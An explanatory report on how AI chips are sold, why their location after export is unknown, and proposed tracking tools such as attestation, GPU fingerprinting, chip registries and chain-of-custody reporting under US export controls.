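# Tracking, registries and location verification for AI chips

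## How AI chips are sold and why their location is unknown

AI chip tracking is the effort to establish where the processors that train and run artificial intelligence are after they are sold, and who has them. Some tracking already happens through export papers, occasional inspections and a software service from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, but most of it is still only proposed. The subject grew out of US export policy. Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to send the most capable AI chips to China, and smugglers have continued to evade the requirement. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests that methods built for export enforcement could later help to monitor international agreements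 on AI.

### The chip and what surrounds it

An AI chip performs very large numbers of calculations at the same time, which suits it to training and running AI models in a data center. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), a type of chip the company first built for computer games. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) attributes their scarcity to the difficulty of making them, which only a few companies can do, and to short supplies of the specialized memory they need. The small number of makers helps with tracking, because every advanced chip is made in one of a handful of factories and a record of it could in principle begin there.

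Almost no one buys an AI chip as bare silicon. The working part is a die, a thin rectangle about three centimeters long, which a packaging plant bonds to stacks of memory. In Nvidia's Blackwell generation, two dies share one package, so the number of "chips" depends on whether one counts dies or packages. The package sits on a module, a small circuit board with its own power circuits and connectors. A typical AI server holds eight modules, along with ordinary processors and network cards, and a data center stacks its servers in racks. Nvidia also designs racks in which 72 GPUs work as one machine.

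Each of these layers can have its own serial number, and a tracking scheme has to pick one. The label on a server is the easiest to read because nobody needs to open the case. But the label stays on the case when someone removes the modules, and technicians often remove modules that fail. A list of servers can therefore be accurate while some of the chips it was meant to cover are in another country.

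A label can also end up on the wrong object. In 2026 US prosecutors indicted three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald say the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for machines already shipped to China. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have concluded that every server was present. An identity stored inside the chip is much harder to move. Advanced AI chips contain a secret key that can be used to prove which chip is which, a process called attestation, but the chip has to be powered on. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a quick screen and attestation as confirmation.

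### From Taiwan to a data center

The H200, for example, is an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2024. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company fabricates the die to Nvidia's design, and contractors package it, test it and mount it on a module. Up to this point, the companies involved are few and know one another. Chip companies have sometimes tracked this stage very closely. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched over a production run at the factory, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is expensive and does not scale to millions of chips.

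Nvidia then sells the module, usually to a company that builds servers, such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of Nvidia's sales channels, some end customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from the server builder, and others buy through a chain of distributors and resellers. The distributors are a few large companies, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, that rarely sell to end customers. They sell to resellers, which are numerous, mostly small and spread over the whole world. The reseller's customer may be a business with its own data center or a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. An H200 that takes the longest of these routes has had five owners by the time it is switched on: Nvidia, the server builder, the distributor, the reseller and the data center operator.

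Nvidia's sales records cover the first of those handovers. After that, the company relies on reports from its customers, who rely on reports from theirs. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave this explanation when he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026), he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, in which computer makers combine Nvidia's chips with other companies' components and sell the machines to data centers or cloud providers.

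Huang had an obvious interest in that explanation, and several senators were unimpressed by it, but the description of the trade is accurate. Jacob Feldgoise, who studies location verification at the Georgetown research center CSET, described the same chain to Tavenner and added that each transaction in it creates an opportunity for smuggling. Most AI chips sold abroad are US designs made in factories outside the United States, so many never pass through a place where US officers could stop them.

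Nvidia may also be unable to account for chips held by a customer it knows and visits. Its staff visited the data centers of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, but Huang testified that during one visit the company would not let them inspect some servers that were still in their boxes. "We got the impression they did not want us to look," he said (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting chips to China, which both companies deny any wrongdoing over. In the written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang conceded that no company alone can stop smuggling, and pointed to Fleet Intelligence, software that Nvidia has since deployed to help detect it.

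### What US law controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs and enforces the export controls and gives each controlled item a five-character code. In October 2022, BIS created 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and other goods that contain them, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*. A chip can cross one border under 3A090 and the next under 4A090 if it is installed in a server in between.

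The entry for 3A090, which BIS corrected in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), rests mainly on a score with the name total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers)

An H200 performs roughly 495 trillion such operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. A data-center chip falls into the class if it scores at least 4,800. A chip that scores as low as 1,600 can also fall into it if its silicon area is small enough.

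Whether a controlled chip needs a license, meaning BIS's permission for the transaction, depends on where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for. The requirement can apply to the first export, to re-export from one foreign country to another, and to in-country transfer to a new user or use within the same foreign country. The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to advanced chips that foreign factories make with US technology, even if the chips have never been in the United States. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide reach.

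The list of destinations changes often. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as well as for China and the other countries already covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites a higher-than-normal risk of diversion in those five countries. It exempts chips destined for companies with a US headquarters or a US parent, provided the government receives certain reports. Policy toward China itself has loosened for some chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200, and began reviewing applications case by case, on certain conditions.

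Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place or user that its export authorization does not allow. An H200 in Shanghai may be there under a license or in breach of one, so its appearance and location alone cannot show whether it was diverted.

The law gives sellers a limited reason to care what happens after the sale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller later does only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips. A seller must ask questions if a transaction shows warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid learning of a planned diversion. An exporter that asked the expected questions and received plausible answers has usually met its obligations. Foreign resellers are liable too, because the controls attach to the goods, but checking their records may be impractical unless their governments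 cooperate.

BIS has better records of chip exports than of what happens to the chips afterwards. Exporters must file the details of a shipment electronically before it leaves, and BIS can consult these filings. They show what has been shipped to a buyer over time, but not what the buyer holds on a given day, and the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require anyone to keep an inventory log. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS otherwise relies on intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures by companies and checks on end users overseas. These sources have led to indictments, but they fall far short of a full count of exported chips. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

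Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report, based on two people with direct knowledge, that US officials secretly hid location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to be diverted. Such a tracker no longer shows where the chips are once somebody unpacks the servers and leaves it behind.

### Four meanings of tracking

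Proposals to "track" AI chips address several separate questions that are easy to confuse. Avellar and Grunewald sort their methods by location, end user and end use. Their "end user" can be either the company that acquires the chips or a company that only gets access to them, and these are different companies when the acquirer rents out its chips. It is clearer to treat the two separately and to add the question of how to identify each chip.

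| Question | Methods that address it |
|---|---|
| Identity: which chip is this? | Serial numbers, attestation, and a registry (a database that links each chip's identity to its recorded owner, location and status) |
| Holder: who has it? | Background checks on buyers, shipping and sales documents, reports of each change of owner |
| Place: where is it? | Inspections in person or by video, requests to send a chip in for checking, timing of the chip's signals, satellite positioning; for large clusters, observation from outside |
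| User: who is running work on it? | Checks by cloud providers on their customers, audits of the computing capacity that each customer receives |

Knowing where a chip is does not establish who owns it or whether it needed a license. Suppose two identical servers sit side by side in a Malaysian data center, one belonging to a company with a US parent and the other to a local firm. Under the November 2026 rule, the first could have arrived without a license, but the second needed one. Delay-based location verification, the most widely discussed way to check a chip's location, times the chip's signed replies to a trusted computer at a known position to calculate the maximum distance between them. It would give the same result for both servers. The result would also stay the same if one tenant of the building sold a server to another, although that sale may itself need a license.

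An entry in an ownership registry may correctly name a company in Singapore as the owner of some servers but be badly out of date about where they are, since the entry changes only when someone reports a change. Checks on buyers can expose a shell company before the export, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that they cannot be used to monitor the chips afterwards.

Of the four, the user is the hardest to identify from the hardware. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by listing smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access as separate ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. In such cases the chip may be at its licensed location and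 still held by the company that bought it, so a location check would find nothing wrong. For this reason, BIS now applies a separate license requirement to data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

The other three questions depend on the question of identity. A satellite image can reveal a building with the power lines and cooling of a large AI cluster, but it can't link any chip inside to an export license. Inspectors in the building can read every serial number, but they can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald observe that even without such a record, a visit can expose a gross mismatch, such as a building too small to house the number of chips its owner is supposed to have.

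## Unique chip identities and registries

The simplest way to identify a chip is to print a number on it. According to Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI*, advanced AI chips leave the factory with unique numbers that are relatively hard to remove. Server builders add their own numbers to the case and the shipping box. A number that is missing from the records or belongs to a different model is good evidence that something is wrong, but a matching number is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because anyone who has seen a serial number can print it on another object.

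The Super Micro case suggests that transferring a server's identifying labels takes little equipment. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that one of the defendants and a broker used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to dummy servers and their boxes in preparation for a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors say some of the same dummies had already been used in an audit by the server builder in August 2025.

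### How attestation works

Attestation relies on a secret inside the chip instead of a number on its surface. The method uses two mathematically related keys: a private key, which makes digital signatures, and a public key, which anyone can use to check them. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the private key from the public one. The procedure runs as follows:

1. During manufacture, the maker fixes a private key in the chip, for example in tiny fuses that nobody can reset, and keeps a copy of the matching public key.
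2. The maker issues a certificate, a short file containing the chip's identity and its public key, and signs it with a private key of the maker's own.
3. A verifier, such as a government office, sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number generated for that occasion.
4. The chip calculates a digest of its firmware (a short code that changes if the firmware changes) and signs the challenge and the digest together.
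5. The verifier checks the certificate with the maker's public key and the reply with the chip's public key. It also confirms that the reply contains the right challenge, that the maker has approved the firmware and that the maker has not revoked the certificate.

The certificate prevents a forger from inventing a key for a chip that does not exist, and the challenge prevents them from recording one genuine reply and replaying it for years. A 256-bit challenge has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible values, so a reply recorded for one challenge will not answer the next one.

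A valid reply proves that someone able to use a particular private key signed it after the challenge was sent, and that the maker had assigned that key to a particular chip. If the key cannot leave the chip, the chip must have been switched on and reachable. The reply does not prove where the chip was, because a computer in Singapore could forward the challenge to a chip in Shanghai and send back the signature, and every check in the fifth step would succeed. Attestation also does not identify the chip's owner. A missing reply is hard to interpret, since a broken chip, a chip in storage and a smuggled chip without an internet connection all fail to reply.

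How reliably a key identifies a chip depends on the chip's physical protection. *OHGOOD*, a proposal for a body to coordinate the governance of computing power, notes that a separate security chip can cost less than a dollar, but recommends putting the key on the same piece of silicon as the AI processor so that nobody can separate them. Nvidia keeps its keys on the chip as part of its Confidential Computing security system, but did not design that system to resist advanced physical attacks.

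Governments that distrust each other would also have to trust the maker not to keep copies of the private keys or build in a back door. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for verifying compliance with rules on large AI training runs, and recommends that chip designers publish the design of the component that guards the keys. Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open component of this type, and by 2023 Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to adopt another, Caliptra. A published design lets outsiders look for back doors, but they still need some assurance that the factory built the chip to that design. Shavit treats supply-chain sabotage as a wider problem that the proposal does not solve.

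### Fingerprints from physical variation

Slight manufacturing differences between any two chips of the same model make some circuits faster than others, and a program that measures these differences can tell the chips apart. Engineers call a circuit used this way a physically unclonable function, because even the factory cannot reproduce its pattern on demand.

Laor, Mehanna and colleagues showed in *DRAWNAPART* (2022) that a website could use such differences to distinguish computers with the same hardware and software. Their program makes several of a GPU's execution units draw points at the same time. It gives one unit a slow task while the others return a fixed value, so the drawing time depends mainly on that unit. Repeating this for different units builds a profile of the chip. They were concerned with online privacy, but the same technique could help an inspector who does not trust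 a chip's key.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tested a related method on data-center chips. Their program makes a GPU's processing blocks race to increase a shared counter. Each block records the value it finds, and the order in which the blocks arrive differs from chip to chip. The verifier supplies a seed, a number that determines which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so a smuggler cannot reuse an earlier response when the verifier sends a new seed.

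The researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the registered fingerprints and tried to identify the chip from the other two. They matched each fingerprint to the registered one with the smallest sum of absolute differences between corresponding values. Accuracy was 98.8 percent using a single run (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 percent) and 100 percent using the better match of two runs (98.5 to 100 percent). A separate test on eight chips with 16 seeds confirmed that changing the seed clearly changes the fingerprint.

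These are good results for a small group of chips that were all registered. The program only had to choose the closest of 24 candidates and never had to reject an unregistered chip, such as one a smuggler would substitute. A working system would need a threshold for rejection, and nobody can set one reliably from 24 chips when the registry may cover millions. Tee and Happel also want to know whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. They have not yet ruled out that an attacker might simulate a chip or run the program faster than expected.

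Speed matters because the fingerprint is meant to be combined with a distance measurement. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the fingerprint's running time varied by just 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the chip could be some 2,900 kilometers further away without a noticeable round-trip delay.

Registering enough seeds for a weekly check over five years would also occupy each chip for about 100 minutes before sale, since eight runs with one seed take about 23 seconds. Chips already in use have no fingerprint on file, so somebody would first have to identify each one by other means.

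### What a registry would record

Keys and fingerprints show which chip is replying, but a verifier still needs a record of who should have it and where. Proposals for a chip registry describe that record only in outline. One existing US rule offers a starting point. For exports of certain high-performance computers, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 743* requires the exporter to report the license number, the date, the carrier, the end user's name and address, and the serial numbers. A registry would need similar details, plus some that follow the chip after its first export:

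| Field | Contents | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial numbers of the package and module; public key from the maker's certificate | Nothing after manufacture |
| Server | Serial number of the machine that contains the module | Installation, removal or repair |
| Owner and operator | Names, addresses and contacts | Sale, lease or takeover |
| Site | Address of the data center or warehouse | A move |
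| Authorization | License number, or the exemption that applies | Export, re-export or transfer to a new user |
| Status | In transit, in use, in repair, lost or scrapped | Any of these events |
| Evidence | Date and type of the latest check | A new report, inspection or attestation |

The registry has separate fields for server and module, so it can show when a technician replaces a failed module, which a list of servers would not show.

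A chipmaker, BIS or an international body could run the registry. The chipmaker could start most easily because it already knows each chip's identity and first buyer. But it has customers to protect, it cannot compel a second or third owner to report, and its registry would cover only its own chips. BIS could make reporting a condition of an export license and punish false statements, but it would need other governments' help to reach many foreign owners. Shavit prefers an international consortium that would act for many governments, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites for its members. The consortium could cover chips from every country, but only if those countries let it monitor their factories.

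Access to the registry also needs limits. The full list would reveal how much computing power each company has and where, which would interest competitors and spies. One solution is to let owners see only their own entries and let prospective buyers check only whether the chip with a given serial number may be sold. Only the enforcement agency would see the full list. This would be harder with an international registry, because rival governments would have to agree on which officials could see whose records.

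### Finding missing and duplicate entries

Some chips may never enter the registry, so its entries need to be compared with the factory's output. Shavit points out that fewer than two dozen facilities could make chips at the necessary level of precision in 2023, and suggests monitoring their production lines, for example with continuous video. Each company that later handles the silicon would be responsible for it until the next one accepts it. Suppose a factory reports 10,000 finished packages and the registry contains 9,940. Investigators would know that 60 were missing, and if the factory had also reported each package's identity, they could tell which 60 and who had them last.

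Random checks can find chips that are registered but have left their recorded site. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed such checks in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Every two weeks, BIS would draw a random set of identities from a registry and require the owners to present those chips. Inspectors would check that the identities matched and look for signs of tampering. If a chip failed to appear, BIS could investigate its present and previous owners, visit the site or temporarily deny the owner further exports.

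A sample drawn from the registry cannot include unregistered chips, so inspectors also need to choose chips in a data center and look them up in the registry. Shavit suggests this as a second layer of assurance wherever governments can detect data centers by other means.

Duplicates are easier to notice but can be harder to explain. Suppose the registry lists H200 module 4471 as the property of a company in Johor, Malaysia. A neocloud in Jakarta then registers a second-hand server and reports 4471 as one of its modules. Software that replaced the old address with the new one would record a move and erase the conflict. It would be better to keep both entries, mark them as disputed and question both companies. The neocloud may have mistyped a digit, or the company in Johor may have sold the module and forgotten to report it.

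If the paperwork does not settle the matter, the registry's operator can send each site a different random challenge at the same time.

- If only Jakarta returns a valid signature, the Johor company has to explain an unreported sale or loss.
- If only Johor does, the number in Jakarta is wrong, and the neocloud has to prove which module it really has.
- If neither does, the operator has learned very little and needs to send an inspector.
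- If both do, either two devices have the same key or one site is forwarding its challenges to the other.

An inspector can resolve the last case by disconnecting each machine from the network and challenging it on the spot. A machine that was forwarding challenges will stop producing signatures. If both machines still sign, somebody has copied the key, and the maker has to revoke the certificate. The inspector can't then tell from the signatures which module is the original, but might be able to tell from a fingerprint registered before sale.

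This test begins only if both sites report. The alleged Super Micro scheme would not have created a duplicate, because the dummies had the expected numbers and nobody in China had a reason to register the real servers. A challenge would have exposed the dummies immediately because they did not work.

### From the first proposals to the present rules

In March 2023, Shavit proposed a directory of chip owners for use in agreements about AI development. Inspectors would use it to choose chips at random and examine records of what those chips had trained. Shavit expected data center operators to manage the reporting without much trouble, since they buy most of the chips. Individuals would be exempt as long as their share of chips stayed small.

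Fist and Grunewald adapted the idea to export enforcement seven months later, in a version that needed no treaty. BIS would collect the data through a new license that it would normally approve, with a duty to report when a chip was resold, destroyed or lost. They thought a pilot could cost less than $1 million if BIS used its existing inspectors. They estimated that a program able to inspect 30,000 chips a year would cost $10–12 million annually, about 5 percent of the agency's 2023 budget. These figures cover the government's costs but not the owners' work of keeping entries up to date.

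Estimates of smuggling have risen since then. Fist and Grunewald guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China in 2023, and estimated that about 1 million were in use outside the United States. The estimate that Tavenner cites for 2024 and 2025, more than 450,000 smuggled chips, is nearly half of that stock. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling was probably already large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Smuggling on this scale makes a registry more useful, but also means that when the registry began, many chips would already belong to owners with strong reasons not to register them.

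Other proposals would widen the registry or make it less dependent on honest reporting. The Next Web (2024) described a plan from Haydn Belfield and other researchers for an international registry of chips destined for AI supercomputers, with a unique identifier on each chip. CNAS (2024) examined on-chip security mechanisms that could help enforce export rules. In comments to BIS that October, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, recommended combining the two approaches in a registry with progressively more direct verification, including on-chip mechanisms to confirm what companies report about location and use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argued in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that location checks could also benefit owners by giving them a cheap way to show that they still had their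 chips.

US rules now require several reports that could supply data for a registry, but they do not create one. The rule on high-performance computers collects serial numbers, and some AI servers may be powerful enough to fall under it. But it applies only to certain destinations and requires only one report, after the export. A January 2025 rule requires some chip factories to report each quarter how many advanced AI chips they have sold to certain designers. These reports list model names and quantities but do not identify individual chips. The factories may also leave out sales to designers on a BIS list of approved companies, so the figures do not add up to total production.

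The export rule of November 2026 added another reporting requirement, as a condition of its exemption for US companies and their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster notes that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report. The requirement therefore covers some sales after the first export, but only those that use the exemption.

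## Reporting each change of owner, from sale to scrapping

A registry entry is only as current as the last report filed. Keeping a full chain of custody (the documented sequence of parties that have held a chip, from factory to scrapping) would require a report of every handover, but US rules require reports for only some. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database that would start at manufacture and log each chip's serial number, past owners, declared use and transfers between organizations or across borders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes building on export licensing by having sellers apply for a license that identifies the chips, the recipient and any transfers already planned.

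### What each report would contain

Every report would need to identify the chips, the changes to their registry entries, the date, and the new holder's ultimate parent company. According to BIS guidance (2026), exporters need a license to supply advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. A report that named only a buyer in Singapore could therefore omit a parent company in China that makes a license necessary.

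The rest depends on the event:

| Event | Who would file | What the report would add |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Chipmaker | Identity of every module, for comparison with the factory's output |
| Assembly into a server | Server builder | Which modules went into which server, and which are still in stock |
| Export | Exporter | License number, carrier, recipient and end user |
| Resale | Seller and buyer | Proof of sale and the buyer's intended use |
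| Lease | Owner | Name of the lessee, length of the lease and who controls the site |
| Repair or warranty return | Operator and repair center | Identities of the faulty module and its replacement |
| Bankruptcy | Court-appointed administrator | Full inventory, and any lender with a claim on the chips |
| Destruction | Last owner and recycler | Method, date and name of the witness |

Two reports of the same event are better than one because officials can compare them. If a reseller reports sending 64 modules and the customer reports receiving 56, BIS can ask about the other eight straight away. Comparing reports does not help if the seller and buyer are working together.

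Bankruptcy is risky because control of the chips passes to an administrator who made no promises about them. The administrator has to raise money for creditors and may never have seen the end-user statement that the company signed. Requiring an inventory at the start of the proceedings would make it harder for chips to disappear before the auction.

Renting out computing power through the cloud doesn't move a chip or change its owner, but it can now require a license. Morrison Foerster explains that the November 2026 rule applies when a data center gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H200s. The rule also covers a change of use after export, even if the current holder wasn't involved in the original sale. A custody system that recorded only sales and shipments would miss such a change.

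### Tracing a sample of chips through the papers

Much of the paperwork already exists, but different companies hold different parts of it:

- The export filing has a transaction number, which the government's system returns to the exporter as proof.
- The license, or the record of an exemption, shows what BIS allowed.
- The end-user statement is the buyer's declaration of who will use the goods and for what.
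- The purchase order and commercial invoice show what the parties agreed to buy and sell.
- The air waybill (for air freight) or bill of lading (for ships and other transport) describes the cargo and the parties.
- Warehouse receipts and inventory logs show what arrived.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors trace a random sample of chips through these papers, much as certifiers do for sustainable commodities. Suppose an auditor picks one module from Nvidia's sales records. The server builder's records should show which server the module went into and which shipment carried that server. The license, export filing, invoice, purchase order and end-user statement should agree on the parties, quantities and destination. The waybill, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse receipt should then show that the goods reached the licensed recipient. Avellar and Grunewald think language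 models could do much of the reading. BIS already has the authority to conduct such reviews, though they found it unclear how systematically it does so.

The record connecting a module to its shipment is usually the weakest. Shipping papers tend to describe goods by type and quantity, so without the builder's records an auditor might establish that 64 servers arrived but not that the chosen module was in one of them. Since January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has required an independent laboratory to review every shipment of chips such as the H200 to China before it leaves the United States. The laboratory could record serial numbers at the same time.

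The sample does not have to be large. If a fraction *d* of the chips have papers that do not add up, a random sample of *n* chips will include at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 2 percent of the chips have bad papers, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of including one. If only 0.2 percent do, the chance falls to 26 percent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits would probably be enough, because a data center needs so many chips to train a frontier model. That argument is reasonable for large diversions with careless paperwork, but a diverted chip with convincing papers would pass however often auditors checked it.

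### Why the trail breaks

Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness and expect them to work mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication. Documents are easy to forge, and a buyer can hide its owners behind other companies. Even genuine documents are hard to collect from many small resellers, often in countries where US officials cannot demand to see them. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend using these checks only to confirm that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers.

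This leaves out indirect sales, where better records are badly needed. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, calls for stronger and more consistent verification requirements for resellers and distributors in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

The law gives sellers a mixed incentive to help. A seller that learns more about its customers' customers risks acquiring the "knowledge" that would make it liable. The ban on deliberate ignorance partly counters this. For example, a company may not tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. BIS guidance from May 2025 also added warning signs, including sudden jumps in orders, residential addresses and data centers with inadequate infrastructure, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But even a seller that asks all the right questions may not learn of a resale that its customer decides on a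 year later.

Penalties are also harder to apply further down the chain. BIS can itself impose civil penalties on a foreign reseller, but a criminal case requires the Justice Department to indict the reseller and have them extradited.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests assigning responsibility for a diverted chip to the latest holder in the chain of custody. A company that sold a chip without reporting the sale would remain responsible for it, so it would have a good reason to report. However, a smuggler could make the last holder a shell company with no assets or staff, so the rule would need to be combined with checks on the buyer before each transfer.

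Trade records sometimes reveal sales that nobody reported to BIS. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. In an earlier investigation with *The New York Times*, C4ADS found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers containing restricted chips from Taiwan and then send similar hardware onward. Serial numbers recorded at both borders would have shown whether these were the same machines.

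Public records show very little of the trade, however. Kondi also found 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutions, at an average price of about $30,000. At that price, the 50 shipments contained around 440 chips. Kondi counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and warns that the true volume is almost certainly higher. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, the H200's predecessor, were smuggled to China through 2025.

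### The reporting duties of approved data centers

The closest thing to a working model is the Data Center Validated End User program, which BIS created in October 2024. BIS approves a data center operator in advance, and exporters can then ship controlled goods to the operator's approved sites without a license for each shipment. The operator must describe its security, customers and ties to blacklisted companies, and its government must give the United States assurances about how the technology will be used.

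An approved operator must report to BIS by July 15 and January 15 each year. Under the rule in the Federal Register (2024), the reports cover:

- the current inventory of the controlled goods it has received;
- when they arrived and who received them;
- how the operator is using its computing power;
- who its customers are and what they use.

Exporters must also tell the operator in writing what each shipment contains, and both sides must keep the notice so an auditor can compare their copies. The operator may move chips within the country only between its own approved sites, and it needs separate permission to re-export them. US officials can review the operator's records on site.

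These reports supply the current inventory that ordinary export records lack. But the reporting rule does not specifically require serial numbers, so BIS could learn that an operator has 8,000 modules without learning which ones. If some of them leave on January 2, the report due on January 15 need not show it, because it covers only the period up to December 31. The next report is not due until July 15. BIS expected only ten applications, so it designed the program for a few large operators rather than thousands of resellers.

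The program's legal position has been confusing for almost two years. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule split the program into "universal" authorizations, which let companies from the United States and certain allies build data centers in most of the world, and "national" ones for specified locations. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. But in May 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* that the rule was still legally in effect. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an unofficial copy of the regulations, still contained the guidelines for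 both types in August 2026.

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, though Morrison Foerster says the repeal covers most of the rule, not all of it. The program is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the repeal would not by itself abolish the program. The program will most likely return to its single 2024 version, but this is not certain because the November rule also amended the part of the regulations that contains the program, and the official summary of the changes does not mention the program.

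### The second-hand market

Export controls continue to apply as a chip ages. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, performs about 156 trillion multiply-accumulate operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is therefore 2 × 156 × 16, or about 4,990, still just above the export-control threshold of 4,800. When a cloud company replaces its A100s, a broker can buy them in bulk and resell them to dozens of buyers who have never dealt with Nvidia.

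Whether BIS learns of such a sale depends on where it happens. Since November 2026, a Malaysian company that sells a used H200 to another Malaysian company has generally needed a license. In a country without that requirement, if the buyer has no Chinese parent company and plans no prohibited use, the seller would have no reason to send BIS the invoice, and the sale may leave no official record.

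Compulsory resale reports would help honest buyers check whether a chip had been reported stolen, but they would not deter a buyer in China who cannot get the chip legally anyway. For the first few years, most used chips would date from before the reporting began, so a smuggler could pass off a diverted chip as old stock. A deadline for owners to register the chips they already have could address this, because any chip still unregistered after the deadline would be grounds for an investigation.

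### Spare parts, broken boards and proof of destruction

Chips also leave service because they fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 8,000 modules would replace about 36 a year.

Suppose the data center starts the year with 80 spares, for a total of 8,080 modules, and uses 36 of them to replace the failures. It returns 20 of the broken modules under warranty and receives 20 replacements. It has another six destroyed and keeps the remaining ten on a shelf. At the end of the year it should have 8,000 modules running, 64 spares and ten broken ones, or 8,074 in total. A check that relied on replies from running chips would find 8,000. An inspector would have to unpack the 64 spares to check them, and would need another way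 to identify the ten broken modules.

A dishonest operator could exploit this by selling working modules and reporting them as broken. A very high failure rate would look suspicious, but a handful of false reports would not, because chance alone would make the annual number of failures vary by about six in either direction. The expected rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about five replacements a year (0.45 percent of 1,056), all at one research center.

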